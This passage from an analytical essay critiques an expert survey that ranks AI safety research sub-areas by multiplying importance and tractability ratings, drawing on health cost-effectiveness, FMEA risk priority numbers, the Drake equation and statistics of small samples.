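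They had invited roughly equal numbers of experts in each category, but some categories got few replies. In February they invited 45 more experts in those categories, but these sub-areas still got too few replies.

The survey left 29 sub-areas unranked because too few people rated them, not because they scored badly. Readers could easily miss this, partly because the survey's summary reports that every sub-area on interacting AI systems ranked in the top 30 "out of 105 total", although only 76 have a rank. The summary makes the same claim about tests for specific dangers, even though one of the four sub-areas in that category was unranked. A funder who sees no privacy research near the top might conclude that experts think little of it, when the survey contains almost no evidence about their opinion. Horton and colleagues' health ranking has a similar gap for treatments whose costs nobody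 has estimated.

The cutoff also nearly excluded the two top-ranked sub-areas. The first had exactly three importance ratings, and the second had three ratings for each statement. Either would have been dropped from the ranking if one of those ratings had been missing.

### Advice to funders, and its limits

O'Brien and colleagues recommend using grants of less than $10 million over two years or less for independent tests for dangerous capabilities, "scalable oversight tools", and testbeds for interacting AI systems. For larger sums over two to five years, they recommend coordinated programmes in AI-related cybersecurity and infrastructure security, where respondents saw important problems that $10 million wouldn't solve. O'Brien and colleagues also call on Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to consider funding the most promising areas directly, and on governments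 to help independent researchers get access to advanced models.

Some of this advice goes beyond the ratings. Scalable oversight, one of the survey's 20 categories, covers ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Its five sub-areas rank between 32nd and 69th. Perhaps O'Brien and colleagues were thinking of the monitoring of LLM agents, which ranks fourth but belongs to another category.

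They also justify the short-term recommendations partly on the grounds that these areas have too little money for the risks involved. No survey question measured existing funding. The main evidence from respondents is that five of the 31 who favoured the leading approaches wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. The survey also notes that evaluations already get substantial attention from AI companies, and that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of LLM agents. The areas may still be short of money, but the promise score doesn't show whether they are.

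O'Brien and colleagues also highlight that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one sub-area 4 or higher on both statements, which they call a strong signal for funders. The result is weak evidence of how much good $10 million would do, because respondents had chosen the categories they knew best, and most researchers would probably agree that this much money would help somewhere in their own field.

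O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They had hoped for more than 53 respondents, and they ask readers to treat the ranking as "one piece of evidence among many". Few people rated each sub-area, so the averages have wide margins of error. The definitions disadvantage long-term and expensive research, which they accepted to give funders usable advice. They chose the topics using their own judgement, and respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list. The field was also changing quickly. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 raised new problems that the survey didn't cover, and by December 2026 the ratings were nearly two years old. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a continuously updated version and suggested paying respondents to increase participation.

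### Reception since 2025

O'Brien and colleagues presented a version of the survey, with "reliability" changed to "safety" in the title, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The clearest use of the survey in policy has been by IAPS, the institute behind it. IAPS mentioned the survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research, where it recommended work on testing models, securing supply chains, monitoring adversaries' AI and making interacting AI systems safe. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo by survey co-author Kraprayoon (2025), similarly argues for research on unexpected AI behaviour, secure hardware and a world with many AI agents.

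No funder or government appears to have said publicly that it used the ranking. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan prioritised interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control (keeping untrusted models from doing damage) and robustness against attack. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced a research programme that adopted the same three areas. These areas only partly match the survey's ranking. Control came 15th, but interpretability sub-areas ranged from 13th to 60th, and robustness to adversarial perturbations (inputs altered to make a model fail) came 65th. In comments published by IAPS, O'Brien welcomed the Action Plan's choices and also asked for work on interacting AI systems.

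Private funders have relied on advisers. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in early 2025 for topics chosen with its technical advisers, but applications closed before the survey came out. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the foundation's 2026 research priorities and credits experts in universities, industry and nonprofits.

Other organisations have started new consultations, which suggests that funders don't think the 2025 ranking settled research priorities. According to the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems*, the National Science Foundation asked for a meeting in April 2026 to identify research priorities for AI security. The foundation was one of the agencies that O'Brien and colleagues had urged to fund their top areas. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries to lift "the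 fog in which today's investments are made".

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. The closest later exercise is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't cite it. It covered only security, with 14 workshop participants rating importance and seven other experts rating effort. It also counted existing projects, and so took account of neglectedness, which the survey left out. The two exercises agree in places. For example, experts in both thought highly of confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, but expected it to be hard.

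No one appears to have published a criticism of the promise score. The objections examined here therefore come from the health debate, where economists and charity evaluators raised them against cost per DALY. There is also no known counterpart to the deworming estimate, so the claim that the promise score misleads funders is, so far, a prediction about what would happen if they followed it.

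## When multiplying two ratings measures anything

Multiplying two numbers measures something when both are amounts and their units fit together. For example, someone who walks at 5 kilometres an hour for 3 hours covers 15 kilometres. Multiplying a hotel's stars by its guests' average rating gives a number that doesn't measure anything. The promise score seems to have the same problem, because it multiplies two degrees of agreement, but it closely resembles a formula whose units fit.

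### Good done per extra dollar

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares world problems using a method that began with Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar into importance, tractability and neglectedness, though it calls the first two "scale" and "solvability". Michael Plant, in *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, writes out their units, following the philosopher William MacAskill:

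- importance: good done per percentage point of the problem solved
- tractability: percentage points solved per 1 percent increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

In the product, the percentage points cancel, the percentage increases cancel, and good done per extra dollar remains.

Suppose solving each percentage point of a health problem averts 1,000 DALYs. The world spends $5 million a year on the problem, and doubling that spending would solve 10 percentage points, or roughly 0.1 points for each 1 percent increase. One percent of $5 million is $50,000, so an extra dollar increases spending by 1/50,000 of a percent.

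1,000 × 0.1 × 1/50,000 = 0.002 DALYs per dollar

That is $500 per DALY averted, an ordinary cost-effectiveness ratio. Multiplying the three factors therefore measures the same thing as a health league table.

Multiplying the two ratings works only when each has a unit. 80,000 Hours used to score tractability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy and 1 percent where it is slow.

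### What the $10 million replaces

The promise score has no factor for neglectedness, but the survey partly makes up for this by having experts estimate what a fixed sum of $10 million would achieve. That is much the same as directly estimating the percentage points of a problem solved per dollar, which is the product of tractability and neglectedness.

For example, suppose researchers are spending $10 million over two years on one area and $200 million on another, and doubling the money would solve 10 percent of either problem. An extra $10 million would double the smaller budget and solve 10 percent of that problem, but it would add only 5 percent to the larger budget and solve less than 1 percent of the other problem. An expert who knows both fields would take this into account without being asked about existing funding.

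Two factors would be enough if raters were asked the right questions. If solving an area's problems completely would cut the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and a $10 million grant would bring 5 percent of that benefit, then multiplying the two gives the benefit a funder cares about, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a disaster.

Respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues rated how strongly they agreed that the money would bring measurable advances. They didn't estimate the quantities above, such as the share of the problem the money would solve. In the $200 million area, a grant that solved half a percent of the problem might still produce measurable advances, perhaps more easily than a grant in a new field with no established tests. An expert could then strongly agree for both areas, and the score would again not reflect neglectedness. Experts may also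 not know how much AI companies already spend on a topic.

The importance ratings have a similar weakness. Severe harm starts at just over 100 deaths, so a sub-area that would prevent a few deadly accidents and one that would prevent human extinction could both get a 5. 80,000 Hours' importance scale runs from saving three lives to eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics, a range of a hundred million to one.

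An agreement rating also mixes the size of an effect with confidence in it. An expert who is sure of a modest advance may strongly agree that $10 million would help, while another who sees a 10 percent chance of solving the whole problem may disagree. 80,000 Hours would value that chance the same as a certainty of solving 10 percent of the problem.

### An order is not an amount

A more basic objection concerns the ratings themselves. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Wheeler distinguishes three kinds of scale by the arithmetic they allow.

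An ordinal scale gives only an order, like first, second and third place in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so addition and subtraction make sense. Temperature in Celsius is an example, but 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, and multiplication and division make sense only on a ratio scale.

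The survey's answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are ordinal. The step from "neutral" to "agree" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and the choice of 1 for "strongly disagree" is arbitrary. O'Brien and colleagues could equally well have numbered the answers from 0 to 4 or from −2 to 2, which would have changed the order of some of the products.

| Sub-area (average importance, average tractability) | Product, answers numbered 1 to 5 | Product, 0 to 4 | Product, −2 to 2 |
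|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning (5.00, 3.50) | 17.50 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics (4.14, 4.20) | 17.40 | 10.06 | 1.37 |
| Access control and interface hardening (4.75, 2.75) | 13.06 | 6.56 | −0.44 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis (2.00, 2.33) | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 puts evaluation methodology ahead of LLM reasoning. Numbering them from −2 to 2 would move optimization and loss landscape analysis, which studies how training arrives at a good model, from last of the 76 ranked sub-areas to 30th. Its averages are both below neutral, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. Access control would fall behind it because its average tractability rating was slightly below neutral.

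Multiplying ratings that run from −2 to 2 makes no sense, so this example shows only that multiplying ratings requires a good reason for where zero is placed. Numbering from 0 to 4 is easier to justify, because if "strongly disagree" means that money would achieve nothing, the score should be zero however important the problem is. The survey counts "strongly disagree" as 1, so an area with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 1 would score 5, which is more than optimization and loss landscape analysis scored.

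### How much the ranking changes

Adding the two averages avoids the problem with zero, because renumbering the ratings from 0 to 4 or from −2 to 2 lowers every total by the same amount. If the product depended heavily on an arbitrary zero, the sums should give a very different ranking.

Adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them leaves the same sub-areas in the top fourteen and the top eighteen. Research on LLM reasoning moves up from 12th to joint 9th. The largest moves are eight places, by access control (44th to joint 36th) and supply chain security (41st to joint 33rd). Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 and multiplying also leaves the same eighteen at the top.

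A little algebra explains why. For any importance I and tractability T:

I × T = [(I + T)² − (I − T)²] ÷ 4

The product therefore ranks sub-areas by the sum of their two ratings, apart from a penalty for the gap between the ratings. Access control has the largest gap in the survey, 2 points, which lowers its promise score by 2² ÷ 4 = 1 point. The next largest gap lowers a score by about 0.6 points. Scores range over more than 16 points, so these penalties seldom change the order by much.

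This answers most of the objection about zero but not the one about unequal steps, because adding ratings also requires equal steps. So does averaging them, which O'Brien and colleagues did before multiplying. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 have the same average as ratings of 4, 4 and 4. But if each rating stood for twice as much as the one below it (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), the averages would be 11.3 and 8. The survey's tables give averages instead of individual ratings, so readers can't recalculate the ranking with unequal steps.

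### When each step stands for a multiple

World problems differ so much in size that 80,000 Hours scores them on scales where two points represent a tenfold difference. For instance, health in poor countries receives about $300 billion a year, while work on the problem of factory farming receives under $100 million. The scores are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the amounts they represent, because log(A × B) = log A + log B.

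Multiplying the scores would be a mistake. Suppose one problem scores 14 for importance, 4 for tractability and 2 for neglectedness, and another scores 6 on all three. The totals are 20 and 18, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good on the first problem. The products are 112 and 216, which would rank the second problem first.

Respondents to the AI survey may have used the agreement scale in a similar way, with each step standing for some multiple. The ratings should then be added, and if a step meant the same multiple for both, the top eighteen would again stay the same. But a step could easily mean a larger multiple for importance than for tractability. If it meant a factor of ten for importance and a factor of two for tractability, tractability should get only about 0.3 times the weight of importance in the sum (log 2 ÷ log 10). Access control would then rise from 44th to 14th,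 and research on LLM reasoning from 12th to 2nd. Evaluation methodology would drop out of the top fourteen.

How much a step on each scale is worth matters far more than the choice between adding and multiplying. Nobody asked the respondents about this, so the ranking assumes that the two ratings deserve equal weight. The 80,000 Hours scales let importance vary by a factor of a hundred million and tractability by only ten thousand, which suggests that importance might deserve more weight. But those scales cover problems as different as red tape for teachers and nuclear war, while the survey's sub-areas all belong to one field and may differ much less in importance.

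Even if the order is right, the scores don't show how much better one area is than another. The top score is only 4.6 times the bottom one. In an earlier list, described in Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI came out more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the gaps between problems are as large as its scores imply, and treats a difference of three points (about a factor of 30) or less as a close call. A funder could use promise scores to decide which proposals to read first, but shouldn't give one area 20 percent more money because its score is 20 percent higher.

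### Whether to split the estimate at all

Some critics object to the three-factor formula even when its units are right. If the factors multiply to good done per dollar, anyone who knows all three already knows the cost-effectiveness, and could perhaps have estimated it more easily without them. To judge a vaccination campaign, an analyst needs to know its cost and how much illness it would prevent, but may not need to know the total burden of the disease or how much everyone else spends on fighting it.

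80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible when the data exist. It uses the three factors where direct estimates are very hard, as in political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. Most AI safety research is original research, so this reply also applies to the survey, at least until someone finds a way to measure how much a research grant reduces risk.

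John Halstead and Plant also disagree about whether neglectedness should be a separate factor. Halstead regards it as one of several influences on tractability. Plant's chapter treats it as a separate factor because returns usually diminish as people solve the easiest parts of a problem first. If two problems are otherwise identical, an extra dollar achieves more on the one that fewer people are working on, so an analyst has to know how much others are spending. The survey's design is compatible with both positions. If experts judge what the next $10 million would do, given everything already under way, their answers already account for neglectedness. Halstead's version fits the survey better than the original formula does.

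Plant also argues that a person must have some solution in mind to say how tractable a problem is. Saying that poverty is a higher priority than climate change therefore means that the best known solutions to poverty are more cost-effective than those to climate change. Funders likewise pay for particular projects. Two experts who disagree about the tractability of a sub-area might simply be imagining different projects.

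Ratings of whole problems can still save time. Plant compares using them to choosing a holiday, where a traveller ends up in a particular town but can rule out some countries without looking at any of their towns. The promise score is suited to ruling out areas in this way. A funder with $10 million to spend on preventing severe harm probably doesn't need a detailed review of mathematical theory that experts consider neither important nor tractable. The score is less suited to choosing between two areas near the top, where the quality of the proposals could easily outweigh the difference in ratings.

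Another common criticism is double counting. A neglected problem may stay serious because nobody is working on it, and may look tractable because nobody has tried the easy solutions. Rating it highly for neglectedness as well would then count the same fact three times. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this weakness in its informal version and offers the stricter definitions partly as a remedy. People who prefer informal ratings can instead judge each factor as if the others were equal, for example by asking how tractable a problem would be if nobody were working on it.

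The survey is less exposed to this problem because it has no neglectedness rating. Neglect could still raise both its importance and tractability ratings, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. When others have already solved half of a problem, there is less left to gain, and the remaining half is often harder. A careful estimate would include both effects.

### The Hanlon method in public health

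Public health agencies have multiplied ratings for decades. The Hanlon method, which dates from 1954, is one of the most common ways to rank health problems, according to *Identification, Evaluation and Prioritization of Chemicals for National Human Biomonitoring Program*, which adapts it for Latvia. *Setting priorities for healthcare interventions in Indonesia* recommends it to Indonesian policymakers.

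Choi, Maza and Mujica (2019), in *The Pan American Health Organization-adapted Hanlon method for prioritization of health programs*, trace its history. The 1984 formula is:

priority = (A + B) × C ÷ 3 × D

A is the size of the problem (0 to 10), B its seriousness (0 to 20) and C the effectiveness of the available intervention (0 to 10). D is 1 if the intervention is acceptable, affordable, legal and otherwise feasible, and 0 if not. Dividing by 3 makes the maximum score 100.

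The formula resembles the promise score, with A + B replacing importance and C replacing tractability. But effectiveness (C) starts at zero, so a problem nobody can do anything about gets no priority. For disease programmes, C is also the product of two real amounts, the percentage efficacy of an intervention and the percentage of people it reaches. A treatment that works for 80 percent of patients and reaches half of them helps 40 percent, which gives a C of 4. A and B are still ratings, as is C for programmes such as health financing.

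The Pan American Health Organization, the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, found that an early adaptation ranked disease programmes unreasonably high and other programmes too low. It therefore redefined every programme as a problem, so that weak health financing, for example, scores highly for size if it affects many people. It also dropped D, added 0 to 5 points for inequity (E) and multiplied by a factor (F) for how well placed the organization was to help:

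priority = (A + B + E) × C ÷ 5.25 × F

In a 2015 trial, representatives of 12 countries gave health governance and financing average ratings of 8.3 for size, 13.4 for seriousness, 4.1 for inequity, 7.1 for effectiveness and 1.1 for F. This programme scored 38.4, the highest of the three that Choi and colleagues show. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections scored 27.3.

F originally ranged from 0.5 to 2, but pilot tests showed that it overwhelmed the other ratings, so the organization narrowed the range to between 0.67 and 1.5 and found the results satisfactory. The change may well have been wise, but it shows that how much a factor counts in a product of ratings depends on its chosen range. Choi and colleagues accept that the ranges may need more tuning and that countries may have applied the subjective criteria inconsistently, but they report that the method was validated against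 a separate, slower exercise with senior health managers in Mexico.

### The risk priority number in engineering

Engineers use a similar number, which has attracted much harsher criticism. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000.

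Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the method on two antibiotics, with a team at each of two English teaching hospitals. They compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents, including seven missed doses, were of kinds that the teams hadn't listed, so no scoring method could have ranked them.

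Shebl and colleagues also judged the multiplication itself invalid, drawing on earlier objections by the engineer Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products. Failures rated 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8, with severity first, both score 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216. Bowles added that comparing the products generally requires using costs to relate a step on one scale to a step on another.

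The uneven jumps aren't a fault in themselves, because if the ratings were true amounts, extra severity should matter more for a frequent failure. Bowles's objection about costs is more serious. It also applies to the AI survey, where access control's rank depends on how much a step of importance is worth relative to a step of tractability.

Wheeler shows what can go wrong without such costs. Under the car industry's rating guide, a dangerous failure scores 360 if it strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it at the design stage. A flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but impossible to catch at that stage also scores 360, though few people would consider the two equally urgent.

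Multiplication can also make ratings look more precise than they are. *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance* calls the change from ten-point scales to a thousand-point one a fictitious increase in resolution. The promise score has the same problem, because it is reported to two decimal places even when each rating has only three or four answers.

Wheeler proposes ranking failures by severity first, and using probability and then detection only to break ties. This avoids multiplication, but it would work badly for the AI survey. Ranking by average importance first would put access control fourth, even though its raters leaned towards thinking that $10 million wouldn't achieve much there.

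The car industry chose a different replacement. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, a joint 2019 handbook from American and German industry groups dropped the risk priority number for a table that assigns one of three priority levels to each combination of ratings. Others still multiply the ratings. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* defends the number as a basis for objective comparison.

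Anyone who draws up a table like the car industry's must decide openly whether a severe but rare failure should come before a mild but common one. The survey's intended minimum of 4 on both ratings is a simple rule of the same kind. If it were applied to each sub-area's median ratings instead of its averages, it would depend only on the order of the answers.

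## What one score hides about uncertainty

Even if both ratings measured real amounts, the promise score could be no more reliable than the two averages behind it. Each average combines answers from between three and 16 people, and other people might have answered differently.

### How errors combine in a product

Suppose an area's average importance is too high by a fraction *a* and its average tractability by a fraction *b*. The product is then too high by a factor of

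(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

When the relative errors *a* and *b* are small, *ab* is tiny, so the relative error in the product is about *a* + *b*. Its square is about *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. If the two errors are independent, they have opposite signs about as often as the same sign, so the 2*ab* term averages out to zero. On average, the squared relative error in the product is therefore about *a*² + *b*².

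If each average is typically off by 10 percent, the product is typically off by √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 14 percent, rather than 20 percent, because the two errors often partly cancel. When one error is much bigger, it accounts for most of the error in the product. Errors of 20 and 5 percent combine to about 21 percent, so asking more people about the better-known factor would hardly reduce the combined error.

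The same rule gives a narrower range for the invented health programme described earlier, where two estimates could each be off by a factor of two and the cost per DALY ranged from $125 to $2,000. Those extremes occur only if both estimates are wrong by the maximum in the same direction. If the errors are independent, applying the rule to the logarithms gives a combined factor of about 2.7 and a range of about $190 to $1,330.

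### Multiplying best guesses

Best guesses can mislead in another way when the uncertainty is very large. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the share of habitable planets with life. Many estimates are far above one, yet nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were certain.

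Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range and repeated the calculation many times, the galaxy was empty 21.45 percent of the time.

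The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But a minority of draws with high results accounts for most of that average, and in half of the draws the expected number is below about nine. A single factor close to zero makes the whole product tiny, and no other factor can exceed 0.2 to make up for it.

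The full model gives a similar result. With ranges that Sandberg and colleagues considered realistic, the average is 27 million civilisations, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52 percent chance that the number is below one. These results depend heavily on their view that estimates of how often life begins could be wrong by 200 orders of magnitude. But a separate calculation that randomly recombined other researchers' published estimates of each factor still gave a 30 percent chance of a number below one, although 64 percent of the published totals were above 100.

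A funder who cares about expected value needs the average, and multiplying the averages of independent factors gives it. The Fermi example shows that the same number can be very misleading about the chance of getting nothing. But the example depends on factors that can come close to zero. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't, so the promise score can't be wrong by 40 orders of magnitude.

Ratings that are close together could still stand for very different benefits. In their ranking of AI security projects, Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given their experts. In their hypothetical example, seven experts rate a project 4 and three rate it 5. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average, is 0.48 on the original scale. After the conversion, the average is 37 and the standard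 deviation is 43.5, so the ten answers that looked like near-agreement now look like wide disagreement.

### Three people at the top

The survey's top sub-area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, has an average importance of 5.00 because all three raters strongly agreed. If a fourth rater had strongly disagreed, the average would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4.00. The score would have fallen from 21.25 to 17.00, and the sub-area would have dropped from first place to a tie for 14th.

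Even a fourth person who agreed, with a 4, would have changed the winner. The top score would have fallen to 20.19, just below the 20.22 for tests of knowledge useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

One more rating changes an area's score less when the area already has more raters. Sixteen people rated the importance of detecting hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth. If a seventeenth had strongly disagreed, the area's score would have fallen from 18.59 to 17.75, and it would have ranked tenth.

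Three ratings of 5 are also weaker evidence than they look. If only half of the experts on a topic would give it a 5, three of them picked at random would all do so one time in eight. With 76 ranked sub-areas, a few such results are likely. The only other average of 5.00 in the survey, for the importance of research on LLM reasoning, also came from three people.

Small groups produce extreme averages more often than large ones, just as a short run of coin tosses is more likely to come up all heads. The survey's results fit this pattern. Four of the top five sub-areas and all of the bottom four had only three or four raters for each question. The thirteen sub-areas with at least ten raters for both questions all ranked between 6th and 72nd. Some of the sub-areas at the extremes may well belong there, but the ranking can't show which.

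### Approximate ranges for the scores

O'Brien and colleagues published variances for 15 of the 76 ranked sub-areas. Dividing a variance by the number of raters and taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how much an average would typically change with a different group of raters.

Seven people rated the importance of multi-agent security, which protects groups of interacting AI systems from attack. Their ratings had an average of 4.57 and a variance of 0.29, so the standard error is √(0.29 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.20, or about 4.5 percent of the average. Six people rated its tractability, with an average of 4.00 and a variance of 0.40, so the standard error is about 0.26, or 6.5 percent. The product of the two averages, a score of 18.29, therefore has a standard error of about 8 percent, or 1.4 points. A 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly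 15.5 to 21.1.

The table gives ranges for six of the 15 sub-areas. The last column shows where each would rank at either end of its range if every other score stayed the same.

| Sub-area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Score | Approximate 95 percent range | Places covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and monitoring LLM agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 | 16.9 to 22.5 | 1st to 16th |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 | 17.0 to 20.2 | 3rd to 16th |
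| Multi-agent security | 7, 6 | 18.29 | 15.5 to 21.1 | 2nd to 24th |
| Datacenter security | 7, 7 | 14.20 | 8.3 to 20.1 | 4th to 71st |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12, 12 | 13.06 | 8.2 to 17.9 | 11th to 71st |
| Causal incentives | 10, 10 | 8.41 | 4.9 to 11.9 | 53rd to 75th |

The ranking does separate some areas. Research on causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to study what an AI system has reason to do, has a range entirely and well below those of the top three, so a funder could reasonably rank it below them. But the order within the top 16 means little, and datacenter security could belong almost anywhere.

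Verifiable architectures are AI systems designed so that people can check their safety. Work on them has a wide range, even with 12 raters, because the raters disagreed so much. With so few answers, the average and variance are enough to work out the individual tractability ratings: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Only two raters were neutral, even though the average of 3.33 is close to neutral.

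These calculations assume that the raters were a random sample of the relevant experts, that the errors in the two averages were independent, and that the averages would follow a bell curve if the survey were repeated many times. Correcting for the small groups would widen the ranges by about 5 to 15 percent. The random-sample assumption is the most doubtful, since about nine in ten of the invited researchers didn't take part. The ranges also don't account for the possibility that the experts are wrong as a group, so they understate the uncertainty in the estimates.

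Most of the top sub-areas have no published variance, so estimating a range for them requires a variance from another source. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, the standard deviation of importance ratings averaged 0.89 across 68 projects. If the AI survey had a similar spread, the range for its top sub-area would extend down to about 15.1, or 27th place. This is probably too pessimistic for a topic that three people rated 5. But estimating the error from those three ratings alone would be worse, because they are identical and would give an error of zero.

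Gekker and colleagues' own ranking has the same weakness. The project rated most important averaged 46.89 on the converted scale, with a standard deviation of 47.63. At most 14 people rated it, so the standard error of its average is at least 12.7. The tenth-place project scored 35.20, which is only 11.69 points lower.

### What separate averages leave out

Averaging each rating separately before multiplying discards any link between one person's two answers.

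Suppose two experts rate an area's importance and tractability. One gives it 5 for both, and the other gives it 1 for both. Importance and tractability each average 3, so the score is 9. The score is also 9 if one expert gives it 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and the other gives it 1 and 5. But multiplying each expert's ratings before averaging gives 13 in the first case (the average of 25 and 1) and 5 in the second (the average of 5 and 5).

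The general rule is:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures whether the same people gave high ratings on both questions. It is the average, across people, of each person's difference from the average importance multiplied by their difference from the average tractability. It is 4 for the first pair and −4 for the second, which accounts for the 13 and the 5.

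Whether to average the experts' scores before or after multiplying depends on why the experts differ. Suppose a room is really 3 metres by 3, and two careless people measure it as 5 by 5 and 1 by 1. Averaging each side before multiplying gives 9 square metres, which is correct, while averaging the two areas gives 13. But if a fitter has to carpet a room that is equally likely to be 5 by 5 or 1 by 1, the fitter will need 13 square metres on average.

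The survey averages the importance and tractability scores separately before multiplying them. If some experts just give higher scores than others, this removes much of the error. If the experts hold rival theories, it can understate the expected value. Someone who believes that verifiable architectures could work may consider them both important and tractable, while a sceptic may consider them neither. A funder who gives each theory an even chance of being right should multiply importance by tractability under each theory, then average the products.

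The survey's tables don't show which importance and tractability ratings came from the same person. If the same 12 people answered both questions about verifiable architectures, the average product of their two ratings must be between 11.25 and 15.33, compared with the published 13.06. If the other scores stayed the same, the area could rank anywhere from 26th to a tie for 55th. How the ratings were paired also affects the error range, which could be as little as 2.7 points either way or as much as 6.7, rather than 4.9.

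Published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation may be linked in a similar way. Sandberg and colleagues report that estimates seem to depend heavily on whether their authors are optimists or pessimists, but drawing each factor from a different author removes that link. They did test two physical reasons the factors might be related, such as life spreading between planets, and found a modest effect.

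### What the survey disclosed

O'Brien and colleagues can reply that they hid very little. Their tables, including the summary at the front, show the number of raters beside every average. They named the sub-areas with the most and least agreement, and warned that the small sample and uneven coverage limit statistical confidence, so the results "should be read as directional". All the ranges above for their scores come from numbers they published, except the one that uses a borrowed standard deviation. By contrast, the main text of the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities* gave only point estimates.

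This reply is largely right about the full report, but not about the score itself. A product of 17.50 looks the same whether it comes from three or four people, as for research on LLM reasoning, or from seven or eight, as for validating interpretability methods. The report also publishes variances for only five of the top 15 sub-areas, and for only one of the top five. The advice to treat the results as "directional" is sensible, but a funder can't use it to decide whether a two-point gap is worth acting on.

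Small errors matter more when scores are this close. The report's discussion gives the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.14, but its table gives 4.00. The higher figure would move the area from eighth to sixth.

The web summary that O'Brien and colleagues published mentions the 53 respondents but omits the number of raters for each area, the ranges and any warning about statistical confidence. It cites "strong expert consensus" in recommending funding for tests for dangerous capabilities, among other areas. Only three people rated tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

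### How people read ranked lists

Publishing the rater numbers helps only if readers use them. No study appears to have tested how funders read this survey, but research on other lists suggests that an item's position matters a great deal.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, sends a weekly email listing its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. According to *It's Good to be First*, the order depends on random factors, so the first paper should be no better than the others on average. Yet papers listed first were about 30 percent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. The study suggests that busy readers skim the first few entries. Someone deciding how to spend $10 million would presumably read more carefully than someone skimming an email. But the top entries in the AI safety ranking are supposed to be better, which gives a hurried reader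 another reason to stop there.

An experiment with health officials is closer to a funder's situation. Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, asked 221 decision-makers in Swedish health care to compare hospitals on four measures of cancer care. Some saw league tables, and the others saw funnel plots, which show each hospital's result against its number of patients. The limits on a funnel plot are wider for small hospitals because chance affects their results more. For each hospital, participants could do nothing, ask for more information or intervene.

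People shown league tables suggested action in 44 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for people shown funnel plots. The funnel plots led to more appropriate decisions on average, which suggests that league tables prompt people to react to differences that may be due to chance. But people shown funnel plots also more often failed to act when they should have. Showing ranges beside the promise scores might similarly make funders less likely to back an area whose average is high by chance, but more likely to pass over one that deserves the money.

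## Whether the score favours areas that experts agree on

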